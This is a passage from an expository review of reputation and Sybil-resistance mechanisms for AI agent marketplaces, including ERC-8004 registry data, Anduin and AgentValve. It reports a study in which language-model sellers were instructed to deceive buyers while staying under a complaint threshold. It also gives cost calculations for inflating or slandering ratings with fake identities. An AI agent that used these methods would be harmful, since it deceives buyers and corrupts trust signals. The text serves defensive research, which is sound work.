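where c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. To set it, the platform estimates the normal rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints, and adds a margin. In the simulated market, mistaken complaints ran at 5% and the platform forgave 7.5%.

The factor k increases the penalty for a given excess of complaints when the seller is highly rated. The study assumes that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so each complaint about that seller implies more deception. With k at about 3.6, the penalty for a seller with a perfect rating is 4.6 times the penalty for a seller rated zero. The platform can't infer this difference in scrutiny from complaints, so its designer has to assume a value for k.

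Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a rule based on the Beta score and 89% when the platform used the new penalty without forgiving anything.

The attackers in the study were sellers that lied about their own products. Some of the language-model sellers were told to lie as much as possible while keeping complaints just below the forgiven rate. They exceeded that rate and lost their ratings, but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A perfectly calculating seller would stay below the rate, avoid any penalty, and mislead an expected 2.3% of buyers. That figure rises to 12.5% if mistaken complaints are four times as common. The penalty fails when misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

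The estimate of the normal complaint rate works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group. A platform that expects more dishonest sellers can base its estimate on a smaller group of sellers with the fewest complaints. The study doesn't measure the share of dishonest sellers at which this stops working.

It also includes no slander, since all of the false complaints are accidental. Judging by the formula, an honest seller with 1,000 customers would get about 50 mistaken complaints, and the platform would forgive 75, so the first 25 planted complaints would have no effect. Each further complaint would hurt a top-rated honest seller more than a poorly rated one. An attacker that planted complaints about most sellers could also raise the platform's estimate of the normal complaint rate, which would let every cheat get away with more lies.

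### How liars profit when everyone keeps records

In *A Reputation Game Simulation*, Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022) directly studied false reports about other agents, using simple programs instead of language models. In most of their simulations, three agents talk in pairs about how honest one of the three is. Each agent has a fixed probability of telling the truth and estimates everyone's honesty from what it hears. It stores each estimate as a pair of counts, much like those in RAPS.

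Listeners consider the speaker's reputation and notice a visible sign of lying, a "blush", in 10% of lies. They believe a speaker that says something unexpectedly bad about itself, since a liar would have no reason to. They also doubt messages that differ sharply from their own opinion, which is a softer version of the deviation test.

Liars adapt to this last clue by starting from what they think the listener already believes and shifting it a little, upwards for themselves and their friends and downwards for their enemies. Gradual slander passes the deviation test in the same way.

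Enßlin and colleagues ran each set-up 100 times. When the least honest agent occasionally told the truth, its reputation averaged about 0.2. (The paper gives its actual honesty as both 0.27 and 0.14.) When it always lied, its average reputation rose to about 0.4, because it never admitted to lying, whereas an agent that occasionally tells the truth sometimes admits that it often lies, and the others believe it.

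The most honest agent told the truth 97% of the time, but its reputation averaged only about 0.65 even when the least honest agent used no special strategy. Its reputation was close to its true honesty in many cases but around 0.3 in others. The other agents sometimes took it for a liar because it said what it believed even when they disagreed. Enßlin and colleagues call this the Cassandra syndrome, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

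A liar that concentrated on slandering its enemies had an average reputation of about 0.45, slightly better than one that lied all the time. It also often left the two more honest agents with almost no reputation.

Distrust of surprising messages had the same drawback here as in the translation example. The most honest agent came to share a well-founded warning about the liar by message 150 in one run without this distrust, but not until message 291 in a matching run with it.

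Repetition could also make listeners less skeptical. In another simulation, a propagandist kept claiming to be almost perfectly honest. Skeptical listeners trusted it even less at first, but after five rounds their opinion of it began to rise. They judged how surprising a message was by comparing it with the last ten, and the propaganda had made large surprises seem normal. The most skeptical listener was affected most, although the propagandist eventually lost its standing again. RAPS uses a fixed tolerance, which a run of surprising messages can't widen.

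Enßlin and colleagues chose many of the game's rules for convenience, and its numbers shouldn't be applied to language models. Unlike the game's programs, a language-model agent could ask a witness for details or compare its story with delivery records. But the liars' method doesn't depend on the programs being simple. Any listener that judges honesty by its own opinion will tend to favor a liar that knows this opinion over an honest witness that contradicts it.

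### When agreement stops being evidence

A listener with no opinion of its own can instead compare the witnesses' reports with each other. This works only if the witnesses are independent, and a simple calculation shows how quickly it fails when some collude.

Suppose many witnesses answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a seller cheats. Honest witnesses are right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. A share q of the witnesses belongs to one operator, and all of these give the same false answer. The listener rates each witness by how often it agrees with another witness chosen at random. The operator's witnesses then get better ratings than the honest ones whenever

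q > 1 − 1/(2a)

If honest witnesses are always right, the operator needs to control more than half of the witnesses. If honest witnesses are right 80% of the time, it needs only 37.5%, and if they are right 65% of the time, just over 23%. This is because honest witnesses sometimes contradict each other by mistake, while the operator's witnesses never do.

Honest agents can lose their independence without colluding. In one simulation by Enßlin and colleagues, the three agents exchanged opinions until they all confidently agreed on too low an estimate of one agent's honesty. Even that agent accepted this estimate, although it could observe its own honesty directly. By then, the agents were largely double counting each other's opinions.

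MiniRep reduces this problem by counting answers from the same model as one source and using a separate model to judge them. RAPS reduces it by relying mainly on each agent's own checks, but a first-time buyer hasn't made any.

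## Fake identities and what they do to public agent ratings

The formula for colluding witnesses treats the operator's share of the witnesses as fixed, but an operator that can create identities chooses its own share. Suppose ten honest customers have rated a seller, and each is right 80% of the time. The operator's identities look more reliable than the honest customers once they make up more than 37.5% of the witnesses, which takes seven identities. Against a thousand honest customers it takes 601, which a program that opens accounts automatically can also create.

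### Why an open system can't just count voices

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that open systems have no general way to prevent fake identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers do work for strangers and protect themselves through redundancy. For example, a user can guard against losing a file by storing copies on several machines, but if one machine poses as several, all the copies may be in the same place. An agent that asks several witnesses about a seller relies on redundancy in the same way.

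Douceur shows that Sybil attacks are always possible in systems where no central authority vouches for identities and participants know each other only remotely, unless all participants have about equal resources and can coordinate. Douceur considers these last two conditions extreme and unrealistic.

A puzzle test can hold each operator to one reviewer identity only if operators have similar computing power and all reviewers take the test at the same time. Suppose a marketplace makes every reviewer solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. An operator with fifty computers can pass as fifty reviewers, because the test measures computing power. If the marketplace tests reviewers at different times, even an operator with one computer can pass as one reviewer at noon, another at 12:01, and so on.

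The result means that a marketplace that counts each identity as one rater can't be sure the identities belong to separate operators. It doesn't mean that every open system is full of fake identities, or that they take no effort to create, since a puzzle still requires work for each one.

An alternative is certification, in which an authority checks who is behind each identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers and found that about half either suggested certification or stated the problem without solving it. Certification suits a marketplace with an owner who can require a business registration from every seller. Reid and colleagues distinguish such settings, where participants accept common rules, from open environments, where agents use public infrastructure that no central authority governs. In an open environment, agents would first have to agree on whose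 certificates to accept, and certification would shut out sellers without documents. The holder of a certified identity could also sell it later.

### A public registry of agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating AI agents in an open environment. It runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain so that no single company can rewrite them. Its registries opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every registration and rating on the three chains up to May 13, 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

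To register an agent, someone pays a small transaction fee and receives a token that represents the agent's identity. The token can link to a file that describes the agent's services and how to reach it. A second registry stores the ratings. Each rating has a number, up to two free-text tags describing what the number measures, and an optional link to a supporting file. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but the researchers found no working version of it on these chains.

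Anyone with a wallet (an account controlled by a cryptographic key) can rate an agent without putting down a deposit, registering, or having dealt with the agent. The registry's only rule about who may rate whom is that it rejects ratings from the wallet that owns the agent and from any wallet the owner has authorized to manage it (the standard calls these "operators"). The registry compares only wallet addresses, so it can't detect that two wallets belong to the same person. The dishonest translation seller can open a new wallet, send it a little money for fees, and praise itself from there.

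Earlier drafts were stricter. The first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required the rated agent to authorize a customer's feedback when it accepted the customer's task. A later draft on Ethereum's site kept this step and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputations of fake agents. Authorization makes slander harder, because a rival has to get the seller to accept a task before it can complain. It does not prevent self-promotion, since a seller can authorize its own wallets, and it lets a dishonest seller withhold authorization from customers who might complain.

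### How many ratings it takes to move an average

The simplest score a buyer can compute is the plain average of an agent's ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and an operator wants the average to be τ. The existing ratings add up to nm, so after one more rating of v the average is (nm + v) / (n + 1). Setting this equal to τ and solving for v gives

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The registry accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so in practice an operator can always submit the rating it needs. If the dishonest translation seller has ten ratings that average 25 out of 100 and wants to raise the average to 90, it needs only one more rating of 11 × 90 − 10 × 25 = 740. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

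A cap on ratings closes this shortcut. If the highest possible rating is vmax and the operator submits k of them, the average becomes (nm + k × vmax) / (n + k). This reaches τ when

k = n(τ − m) / (vmax − τ), rounded up

With a cap of 100, the seller needs 10 × 65 / 10 = 65 top ratings instead of one. This number grows in proportion to the number of existing ratings. It also rises steeply as the target approaches the cap, so an average of 95 would take 140 top ratings. Slander works the same way with the lowest rating. If the lowest rating is zero, 20 of them reduce the average of an honest seller with ten ratings from 75 to 25.

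A cap protects agents with long records much better than those with short ones. If an agent's only rating is 80, a single rating of 100 raises its average to 90. Short records are normal in the registry, where rated agents average two ratings on Ethereum, four on Base and seven on BNB Smart Chain.

The fees are also small. At the median fee, the translation seller's 65 ratings would cost about 18 cents on Base and $3.60 on Ethereum. The seller could send them all from one wallet, because the registry doesn't limit how often a reviewer rates the same agent. On Base, the researchers found a reviewer that had rated one agent 1,181 times.

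They recommend limiting each reviewer's contribution and replacing the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values. The rating of 740 would have little effect on a median. But a median fails once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, so eleven ratings of 100 from eleven wallets would raise the seller's median to 100, whereas raising a capped average to 90 takes 65.

### What manipulation costs and what it could gain

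The study uses 90 as the score at which a buyer might trust an agent. On all three chains, the median agent needed only one more rating to pass that score, so the median cost of manipulation was a single fee. On Base, this fee was $0.0027. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the fee, and the mean agent had received $16.74. These figures cover only agents with at least one traceable payment.

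The ratio of 259 overstates the likely profit because the $0.70 is a typical agent's total earnings, while an attacker gains only from the extra customers that a better score brings. But the researchers left out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments made through an escrow account, so some agents earned more than the data show. The study establishes that manipulation is affordable, but it doesn't measure whether the scores influenced anyone's choice of agent, so we still don't know whether manipulation is profitable.

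### What the researchers found in the registries

The researchers flagged a reviewer as a Sybil if its wallet got its first money from the same source as another reviewer's. They then removed the flagged reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
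| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings flagged | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with a flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
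| Median fee per rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On BNB Smart Chain and Base, removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents with no record. A buyer that trusts the raw data therefore treats these agents as having a history when it should treat them as unknown.

Reviewers can attach a payment record or a task number to a rating, but hardly any do. The researchers also checked whether Base reviewers had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for a service when they request it. These payments are in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The wallets of 93.8% of reviewers had never sent such a payment, and those reviewers wrote 94.9% of the ratings. Some may still have been real customers, since a customer can use a free service, pay by other means, or pay from one wallet and review from another. But a buyer reading the registry can't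 tell them from people who invented their reviews.

Even honest ratings can produce a meaningless average, because reviewers use the number for different things. Some give a score out of 100, and others give a score out of five, a yes-or-no answer, or a sum of money. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures. Tags don't solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum used both the five-point and the 100-point scale under the same "review" tag. If an agent has one rating of 100 and a monitoring program adds a 1 to confirm that the agent is reachable, the average falls to 50.5, although both reports were favorable.

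### How reliable the Sybil count is

A new wallet can't submit a rating until somebody sends it currency for fees. The researchers identified each reviewer's first sender, then that sender's first sender, and so on back to a root. They grouped reviewers that shared a root, even across different chains. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because an operator with eighty wallets has to fund them all somehow.

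Honest strangers who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange can also have the same first funder, because exchanges pay many customers from the same few wallets. The researchers excluded smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money automatically, because many users may share one. The paper describes no similar step for exchange wallets.

Platforms could cause false positives in the same way if they give new users a little money for fees. The study found platforms handing out agent identities in bulk. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. The researchers point out that a platform can do this without operating every agent. Similarly, a platform that funds reviewers' wallets may not control them.

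The payment records add to the doubt. On Base, 770 ratings cite a payment, and the researchers flagged 713 of them. They conclude that a cited payment is not evidence of whether a rating is genuine, since nobody verifies it. But they report that 669 ratings on Base cite a code that matches a real payment, and that all but one of these payments went to the escrow account of a marketplace for agent services. So at least 612 of the flagged ratings cite a real payment. Operators may have paid themselves or copied the codes from other people's payments, but many of these reviewers may also have been real customers whose wallets had a common funder.

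To support their count, the researchers looked at how the flagged groups behaved, and some of the examples are hard to explain innocently:

- On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 in one 24-hour period. Nearly three-quarters of the scores were exactly 70.
- On Ethereum, nine wallets wrote 90 ratings of just three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.
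- On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

The Base group also shows that the method can miss fakes, because the exclusion of smart contracts removes the link between those 80 wallets.

The examples support the overall count more strongly on some chains than on others. On BNB Smart Chain, the 20 wallets alone wrote about 74% of all ratings, so the conclusion that few independent voices exist there would hold even if many reviewers were wrongly flagged. On Ethereum, flagged reviewers wrote an average of fewer than three flagged ratings each, compared with about eleven ratings for the other reviewers. Throwaway wallets might produce that pattern, but so might ordinary customers who bought their currency on an exchange. The 73.5% figure for Ethereum is therefore the least reliable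 of the three.

The paper calls the groups "candidate" campaigns when it explains the method, but its summary says the reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Repeating the count without known exchange wallets would show how much the result depends on them. However, an operator could then avoid detection by funding each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal from an exchange.

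Even a correct flag shows only that one operator controls several reviewers, and their ratings may still be accurate. For example, a monitoring service might test thousands of agents from twenty wallets and report its results accurately. A buyer could reasonably use those reports if it counted them as coming from one source.

### Which agents gained

If operators mainly used fake reviewers for self-promotion, flagged ratings should raise scores. The researchers could test this only for agents that still had other ratings after removing the flagged ones. Ethereum had 164 such agents, and the flagged ratings had raised their scores by a median of 11 points.

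The increase was largest for the agents that a buyer might hire. Among rated Ethereum agents, 81% of those with a valid file and a declared service had flagged ratings, compared with 9% of those with no link to a file. Where a comparison was possible, the flagged ratings raised the scores of service-offering agents by a median of 15.9 points. The researchers infer that attackers deliberately targeted valuable agents. This is plausible, but mixed scales could explain part of the score increase. If the flagged reviewers gave scores out of 100 while the others recorded yes-or-no checks as 1 or 0, removing the flagged ratings would lower the average even if every rating was honest.

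The other two chains don't fit the same explanation. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points, perhaps because so many were scores of 70 from an automated template. On Base, the median change was close to zero, and flagged ratings appeared on nearly every kind of agent, including 98.5% of the 11,800 rated agents that had no link to a file and so gave buyers no service description or contact address. The researchers describe this as automated seeding. It is unclear who would gain from rating agents that nobody can hire.

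### The standard's defense

The designers of ERC-8004 intended buyers to filter ratings by reviewer rather than use the raw average. In the draft on Ethereum's site, they warned that summaries not filtered this way are open to Sybil and spam attacks, and said they expected others to build systems that rate the reviewers. The version in use requires the caller to supply a list of reviewers, and Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, the documentation for a software library, states that the list must not be empty.

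This design is reasonable for a public record because a buyer that already knows fifty reliable reviewers can count only their ratings, and then it doesn't matter how many new wallets an operator creates. Different buyers can also trust different reviewers without a central authority.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet. Filtering by tag doesn't help much either, since ratings with the same tag can use different scales. Outside services that compute better scores still rely on the same unverified ratings.

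The required list is also a weak safeguard by itself. The registry can return the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, and a careless programmer can pass that whole list back, which meets the requirement but filters out nobody. Some services apply their own filters. Quicknode's (2026) registry explorer calculates its score only from values between 0 and 100 under approved tags. This would exclude the translation seller's rating of 740, but not 65 ratings of 100 under an approved tag.

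Strict filtering may also leave no reviews to read. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David studied Ethereum up to June 9, 2026 and found that about 95% of agents had no reviewers. Most of the rest had only one, and registered agents rarely rated each other. One reader replied that agents may deal with and evaluate each other without recording it on the blockchain. If so, agents know more about one another than the registry shows, but a newcomer can't look up that knowledge.

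The buying agent looking for a translator is such a newcomer. It has no list of reliable reviewers, and it can't build one by counting who praises whom, because an operator can create reviewers that praise each other. It needs at least one reviewer that it trusts for some other reason. Methods that trace trust from one identity to the next also start from such a reviewer.

### Many agents with one owner

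Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook figures that show the gap between identities and owners on a larger scale, with more than 1.5 million agents and about 17,000 human owners. The average is about 88 agents per owner, but a few owners with very large fleets could account for most of the agents.

An owner can have honest reasons for running many agents. A translation company might run a separate agent for each pair of languages, and a developer might create dozens for testing and then forget about them. On ERC-8004, for example, the Olas platform holds 605 agent identities in one shared contract, each linked to a different service. Running many agents becomes deceptive when they pose as unrelated parties to recommend the same seller or attack its rival.

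Reports from an honest fleet still need discounting, because its agents may run on the same model, follow similar instructions and read the same sources. If the correlation between their errors is even 0.1, 88 reports are worth about nine independent ones by the formula for partly dependent reports.

A reputation system could allow large fleets and still limit their influence by counting each owner once, but it would have to know who owns which agents. On BNB Smart Chain, ownership appears widely spread, with the top 1% of wallets holding only 12% of the agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. Yet 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same one-line description of a trading agent. A platform may have registered them for thousands of separate users, or one operator may have opened thousands of wallets, and the number of wallets would look the same in both cases.

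## Ratings that make fake identities expensive

A designer who can't stop an operator from creating fake identities can still make those identities much less useful. The usual approach starts from participants the buyer already trusts and lets a stranger's rating grow only through real dealings with those participants.

### Why a score can't treat everyone alike

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no useful symmetric score is immune to Sybil identities. A symmetric score, such as a seller's plain average rating, depends only on the pattern of who rated or paid whom, not on who the participants are.

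An operator can defeat a symmetric score by copying the market's ratings. Suppose a market has fifty participants, and the dishonest translation seller's operator creates fifty new identities that rate each other in exactly the same pattern as the real participants. One of the new identities then matches the best-rated real seller in everything but name, so a symmetric score must give both the same value. The operator now owns an identity that is tied for first place. Giving everybody the same score would resist this attack, but buyers could not use the scores to choose between sellers.

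The fake identities don't fool a buyer that calculates scores from its own position in the network, because none of them has dealt with the buyer or with anyone the buyer has dealt with. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores are Sybilproof.

### What "Sybilproof" can mean

One such score is the maximum flow from the buyer to a seller. Each trust link is like a water pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust one participant has in another. The seller's score is the most water that can flow from the buyer to the seller through all the pipes at once. This flow can't exceed the combined capacity of any set of pipes whose removal would cut the seller off from the buyer.

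Suppose honest participants have given an attacker links worth 5 in total. At most 5 units can then reach the attacker's identities, no matter how many there are or how large the links between them. Extra identities can't raise the attacker's score above what it would get with one, so maximum flow is "value-Sybilproof".

A stricter standard, "rank-Sybilproof", also requires that extra identities never help the attacker overtake anyone who was ahead of it. Maximum flow fails this if the attacker can move links it has given to others. Suppose the buyer gives the attacker a link of 5 and an honest seller a link of 3, and the attacker gives the honest seller another link of 3. The honest seller scores 6 and the attacker 5. If the attacker moves its link to a Sybil identity that nobody else trusts, the honest seller drops to 3 and the attacker, still at 5, is ahead.

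*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes maximum flow as meeting both standards. That is right for the attacks the paper defines, which add identities and links but remove none. A score based only on the shortest chain of links from the buyer meets both standards even if the attacker can move its links. Any participant ranked above the attacker is closer to the buyer, so the shortest chain to that participant doesn't pass through the attacker.

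Neither score limits the attacker's total gain. A hundred Sybil identities behind the attacker can each have a maximum flow of 5, and each may win some business with it. Stannat and colleagues call an attack "strongly beneficial" if the attacker's gains can grow without limit relative to its contribution, and maximum flow is vulnerable to such attacks.

### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted peers

EigenTrust, the file-sharing method that served as a comparison in the MiniRep tests, gives every participant (or peer) a single score that everyone shares. Each peer divides its trust among the peers that have served it well, and trust then passes from peer to peer along these links. A fixed fraction a of all trust always goes to a few peers that the designers chose in advance:

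score = (1 − a) × (trust received from other peers) + a × (share reserved for pre-trusted peers)

The score isn't symmetric, because it depends on which peers are pre-trusted. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply, and an isolated copy of the network scores zero because no trust flows into it.

EigenTrust escapes the impossibility result but still isn't value-Sybilproof. Suppose an attacker has gained a little trust from honest peers. It creates one Sybil identity, and the two pass all their trust back and forth. If a is 0.15 and none of the trust the attacker passes on would otherwise have come back to it, its score rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6. EigenTrust blocks Sybil identities that no honest peer trusts, but it lets an attacker multiply any trust that honest peers give it by mistake.

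Traupman's *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* goes further than requiring a few special peers and calls full personalization a necessary condition for a Sybilproof system. But a personalized score can still fail in practice. Stannat and colleagues discuss a version of PageRank, Google's early method of ranking web pages, that starts from one participant. The scores add up to at most 1, so Sybil identities can't inflate the total indefinitely, but an attacker that exchanges heavy links with a single Sybil identity can get far more work from others than it contributes.

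### Anduin: ratings from past payments

Anduin, the system that Ramji and colleagues built on their payment data, uses the buyer's own past purchases instead of pre-trusted peers. Each buyer and each provider (a seller of a service) is a point in a network. A line connects a buyer to each provider they have paid in the past 90 days, and in the simplest version the line's capacity is the amount paid.

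Suppose the agent looking for a translator already pays a proofreading service, and another customer of that service, called a co-user, pays a translator. Anduin goes from the agent to the proofreading service, then to the co-user, then to the translator. It rates only providers it can reach in these three steps.

The paper's example shows how the payments turn into a rating. The buying agent has paid the proofreading service $4. One co-user has paid $8 to the proofreading service and $8 to the translator, and another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate the translator:

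- Plain flow gives 4, because everything has to pass through the buying agent's own $4 link.
- Summed flow gives 5. It lets each co-user use the $4 link separately, so the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 1.
- Amplified flow gives 8. Two co-users connect the proofreading service to the translator, so it doubles the $4 link to 8 and lets the co-users share it in any proportion.

The two looser versions exist because plain flow gives too many providers the same score to rank them well. Many providers reach the limit set by the buyer's own spending, and 78% of the buyers tested got ties.

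### Why a fake provider has to spend real money

Suppose an operator sets up a fake translator that has never had an honest customer. Every route to it then passes through buyer identities that the operator controls. These identities can pay the fake translator any amount at almost no cost, because the operator loses only the transaction fees. But they count as co-users only if they have also paid a provider that the buying agent uses. That provider is honest, so the operator doesn't get that payment back.

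If the operator pays such providers m dollars in total, those payments act as pipes with a total capacity of m between the buying agent and the fake translator, so no more than m can get through, however many identities the operator creates. Ramji and colleagues prove this limit for all three ratings. Plain flow also can't exceed what the buying agent has spent.

Even with this guarantee, extra identities help the operator reach the limit. If the operator's only buyer identity pays the proofreading service $10, the fake translator's summed or amplified rating is 4. If the operator splits the same $10 among three buyer identities, with none paying more than $4, the rating rises to 10. Summed and amplified flow are therefore not value-Sybilproof, although plain flow is.

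None of the three limits the number of fake providers either. Anduin rates each candidate separately, so the operator can reuse the same $10 to support more fake translators, paying only the extra fees. An operator that has paid for first place could fill the rest of the top ten for little more money.

### Accuracy and the cost of an attack

A rating that is hard to fake is useful only if it also helps buyers choose. Tang's *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (2008) described the lack of good metrics for comparing systems as the field's main problem. Ramji and colleagues measure both accuracy and the cost of manipulation on the same data.

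In that data, 162,882 buyers made 66 million payments to 50,390 providers. For the test, the researchers calculated ratings from the 90 days before June 21, 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the following 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers active in the 90-day window could be tested. Most bought nothing in those 30 days, and most of the others didn't move to a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid.

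The table shows how often each method ranked the buyer's actual choice first, out of an average of 381 candidates. It also shows the minimum an attacker must spend to put a fake provider first on the lists of different groups of buyers, or in the top 25 on every list. Collaborative filtering, the standard method for comparison, counts how many co-users have paid a candidate, regardless of how much they paid.

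| Method | Actual choice ranked first | First for all 813 buyers | First for the 79 biggest spenders | First for the biggest spender | Top 25 for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $53 | $1.86 | $50 |
| Plain flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $4,096 | $289 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $3,183 | $289 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $5,490 | $291 | $554 |

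Amplified flow predicted choices about as well as collaborative filtering and cost 23 times as much to manipulate. Weighting payments differently raises its accuracy to 23.6%, but the attack costs apply to the version in the table. Ranking providers by their total number of customers put the right one first only 3.7% of the time.

The $8,259 is 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent, but only about $10 per buyer. That is still far more than the quarter of a cent it costs to submit one ERC-8004 rating on Base. Small buyers get less protection than the average suggests, since extending the attack from the 79 biggest spenders to all 813 buyers adds $2,769, or less than $4 for each additional buyer.

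The biggest spender is an even more tempting target. It had spent $12,612 in 90 days, about $140 a day, and an attacker could put a fake provider at the top of its list for $291. If that provider won all the buyer's spending, the attacker would recover its costs in just over two days. It would probably win much less, since a buyer may need several kinds of service or check a provider before paying it. Even so, a big buyer can't rely on the rating alone.

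The attack might also cost less than these figures, which count all payments to honest providers as losses even though those payments buy real services. An operator that needs proofreading anyway can pay for it through its fake buyers and spend almost nothing extra.

### Where Anduin's guarantee ends

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. An operator can break this assumption by running one useful service. Suppose the buying agent has spent $5 at a proofreading service that secretly belongs to the fake translator's operator. Each Sybil identity can pay $5 to the proofreading service and $5 to the fake translator, and both payments go to the operator. Every new identity adds $5 to the summed rating and costs the operator only two transaction fees, a total of about 3.4 cents at the average fee in the study. Amplified flow is vulnerable to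 the same attack.

Plain flow is more robust because routes through the dishonest proofreading service can never carry more than the $5 the buying agent spent there. The rating that is most expensive to attack under the proof's assumptions is therefore less protected than plain flow when one of those assumptions fails.

The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the fake provider. The limit on false ratings therefore doesn't apply to a translator that serves real customers well and then starts cheating, because it earned its routes legitimately.

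Even a cheated customer can improve a provider's rating, because a payment shows only that someone used the service. Anduin doesn't include complaints, and half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have left unhappy. Counting the days on which a buyer paid a provider gives more weight to repeat customers. This raised the accuracy of amplified flow to 25.5%, the best result in the study. Ramji and colleagues left this count out of their main attack tests because they couldn't put a dollar price on the days an attacker would have to wait.

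The accuracy figures have the same weakness, since they measure whether Anduin predicts what buyers choose next. Buyers may choose badly, and the study has no data on whether they were satisfied.

Anduin can't rate providers for a buyer that has made no payments. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such a buyer start from a curated list of providers, which would bring back a central authority for the first purchase. Once the buyer has paid one seller, Anduin can start to rate other providers, if that seller has other customers who also buy elsewhere.

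Circle, whose research group built Anduin, issues USDC, the currency used to settle most of these payments. The company would benefit if agents had to pay in a traceable currency to build a reputation. This financial interest doesn't affect the proof, but it is a reason for outside researchers to repeat the accuracy and cost tests.

### AgentValve: limiting the loss

Anduin and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) build on Bazaar, a 2011 proposal for online marketplaces that used maximum flow to decide whether a single sale was too risky. Anduin turns the flow into a ranking. *AgentValve* stays closer to Bazaar and limits how much money a buyer can send to a seller.

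Each trust link in AgentValve has a capacity in money. If the buying agent trusts a comparison service up to $10, and that service trusts a translator up to $6, the buying agent can send the translator at most $6 by that route. A program on a blockchain checks the route, transfers the payment and reserves the capacity the payment used, so no other payment can use it at the same time.

The buyer then reports on the deal. Positive feedback frees the reserved capacity and gives the buyer a direct link to the seller, equal to the amount paid. Neutral feedback only frees the reserved capacity. Negative feedback destroys the reserved capacity on every link along the route. If the buyer says nothing before a deadline, AgentValve treats the silence as neutral feedback.

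Reserving capacity stops an attacker's identities from each using the same links in full. If honest agents have given those identities links worth $20, the identities together can put at most $20 of honest agents' money at risk at any moment. With plain maximum flow, each identity could show the full $20 separately.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. The amount at risk stayed the same however many identities they used, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two policies that only added up positive reports or payments. This result follows directly from the rules, so the test mainly shows that the program enforces them.

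The limit caps losses at any one moment, but not over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the capacity comes back and the attacker can take another $20. Good feedback also raises the limit, so a seller can earn a larger one before it cheats.

Dishonest buyers can attack the system too. A buyer that pays honest sellers and leaves positive feedback gains links into the honest network. It can later send payments along those links and complain about the payments, which destroys trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trust destroyed can't exceed the amount the attacker has paid to honest agents times one less than the maximum route length. If routes can have ten links, $1 of payments can destroy up to $9 of trust capacity. On a network built from real Ethereum payments, the average was at most $3.60 per dollar. The attacker may get refunds, which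 the proof doesn't subtract, so its real cost could be lower.

A buyer can also tie up capacity without complaining, by making a payment, waiting for the deadline and then doing it again.

### How many honest payments get through

AgentValve's limits on fraud are useful only if honest payments still get through, and on the Ethereum network many didn't. It had 1,055 owners of registered agents, with links based on past transfers between them. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. The network didn't have enough capacity for 44 of them by any route. AgentValve admitted 50 when routes could have up to ten links, but only 13 when each payment had to use a single route of at most two links.

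Even 50% is optimistic for strangers, because every payment in the test was between owners already connected by a chain of links. Fewer than 2% of all possible buyer-seller pairs in the network had such a chain. Many of the chains also depended on the same few links. In a separate test, removing the most important link disconnected almost 12% of the connected pairs.

A busier market might not have this problem. On an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the system admitted all 100 payments when route limits were generous. But those links were spread evenly, and a real market may depend on a few hubs.

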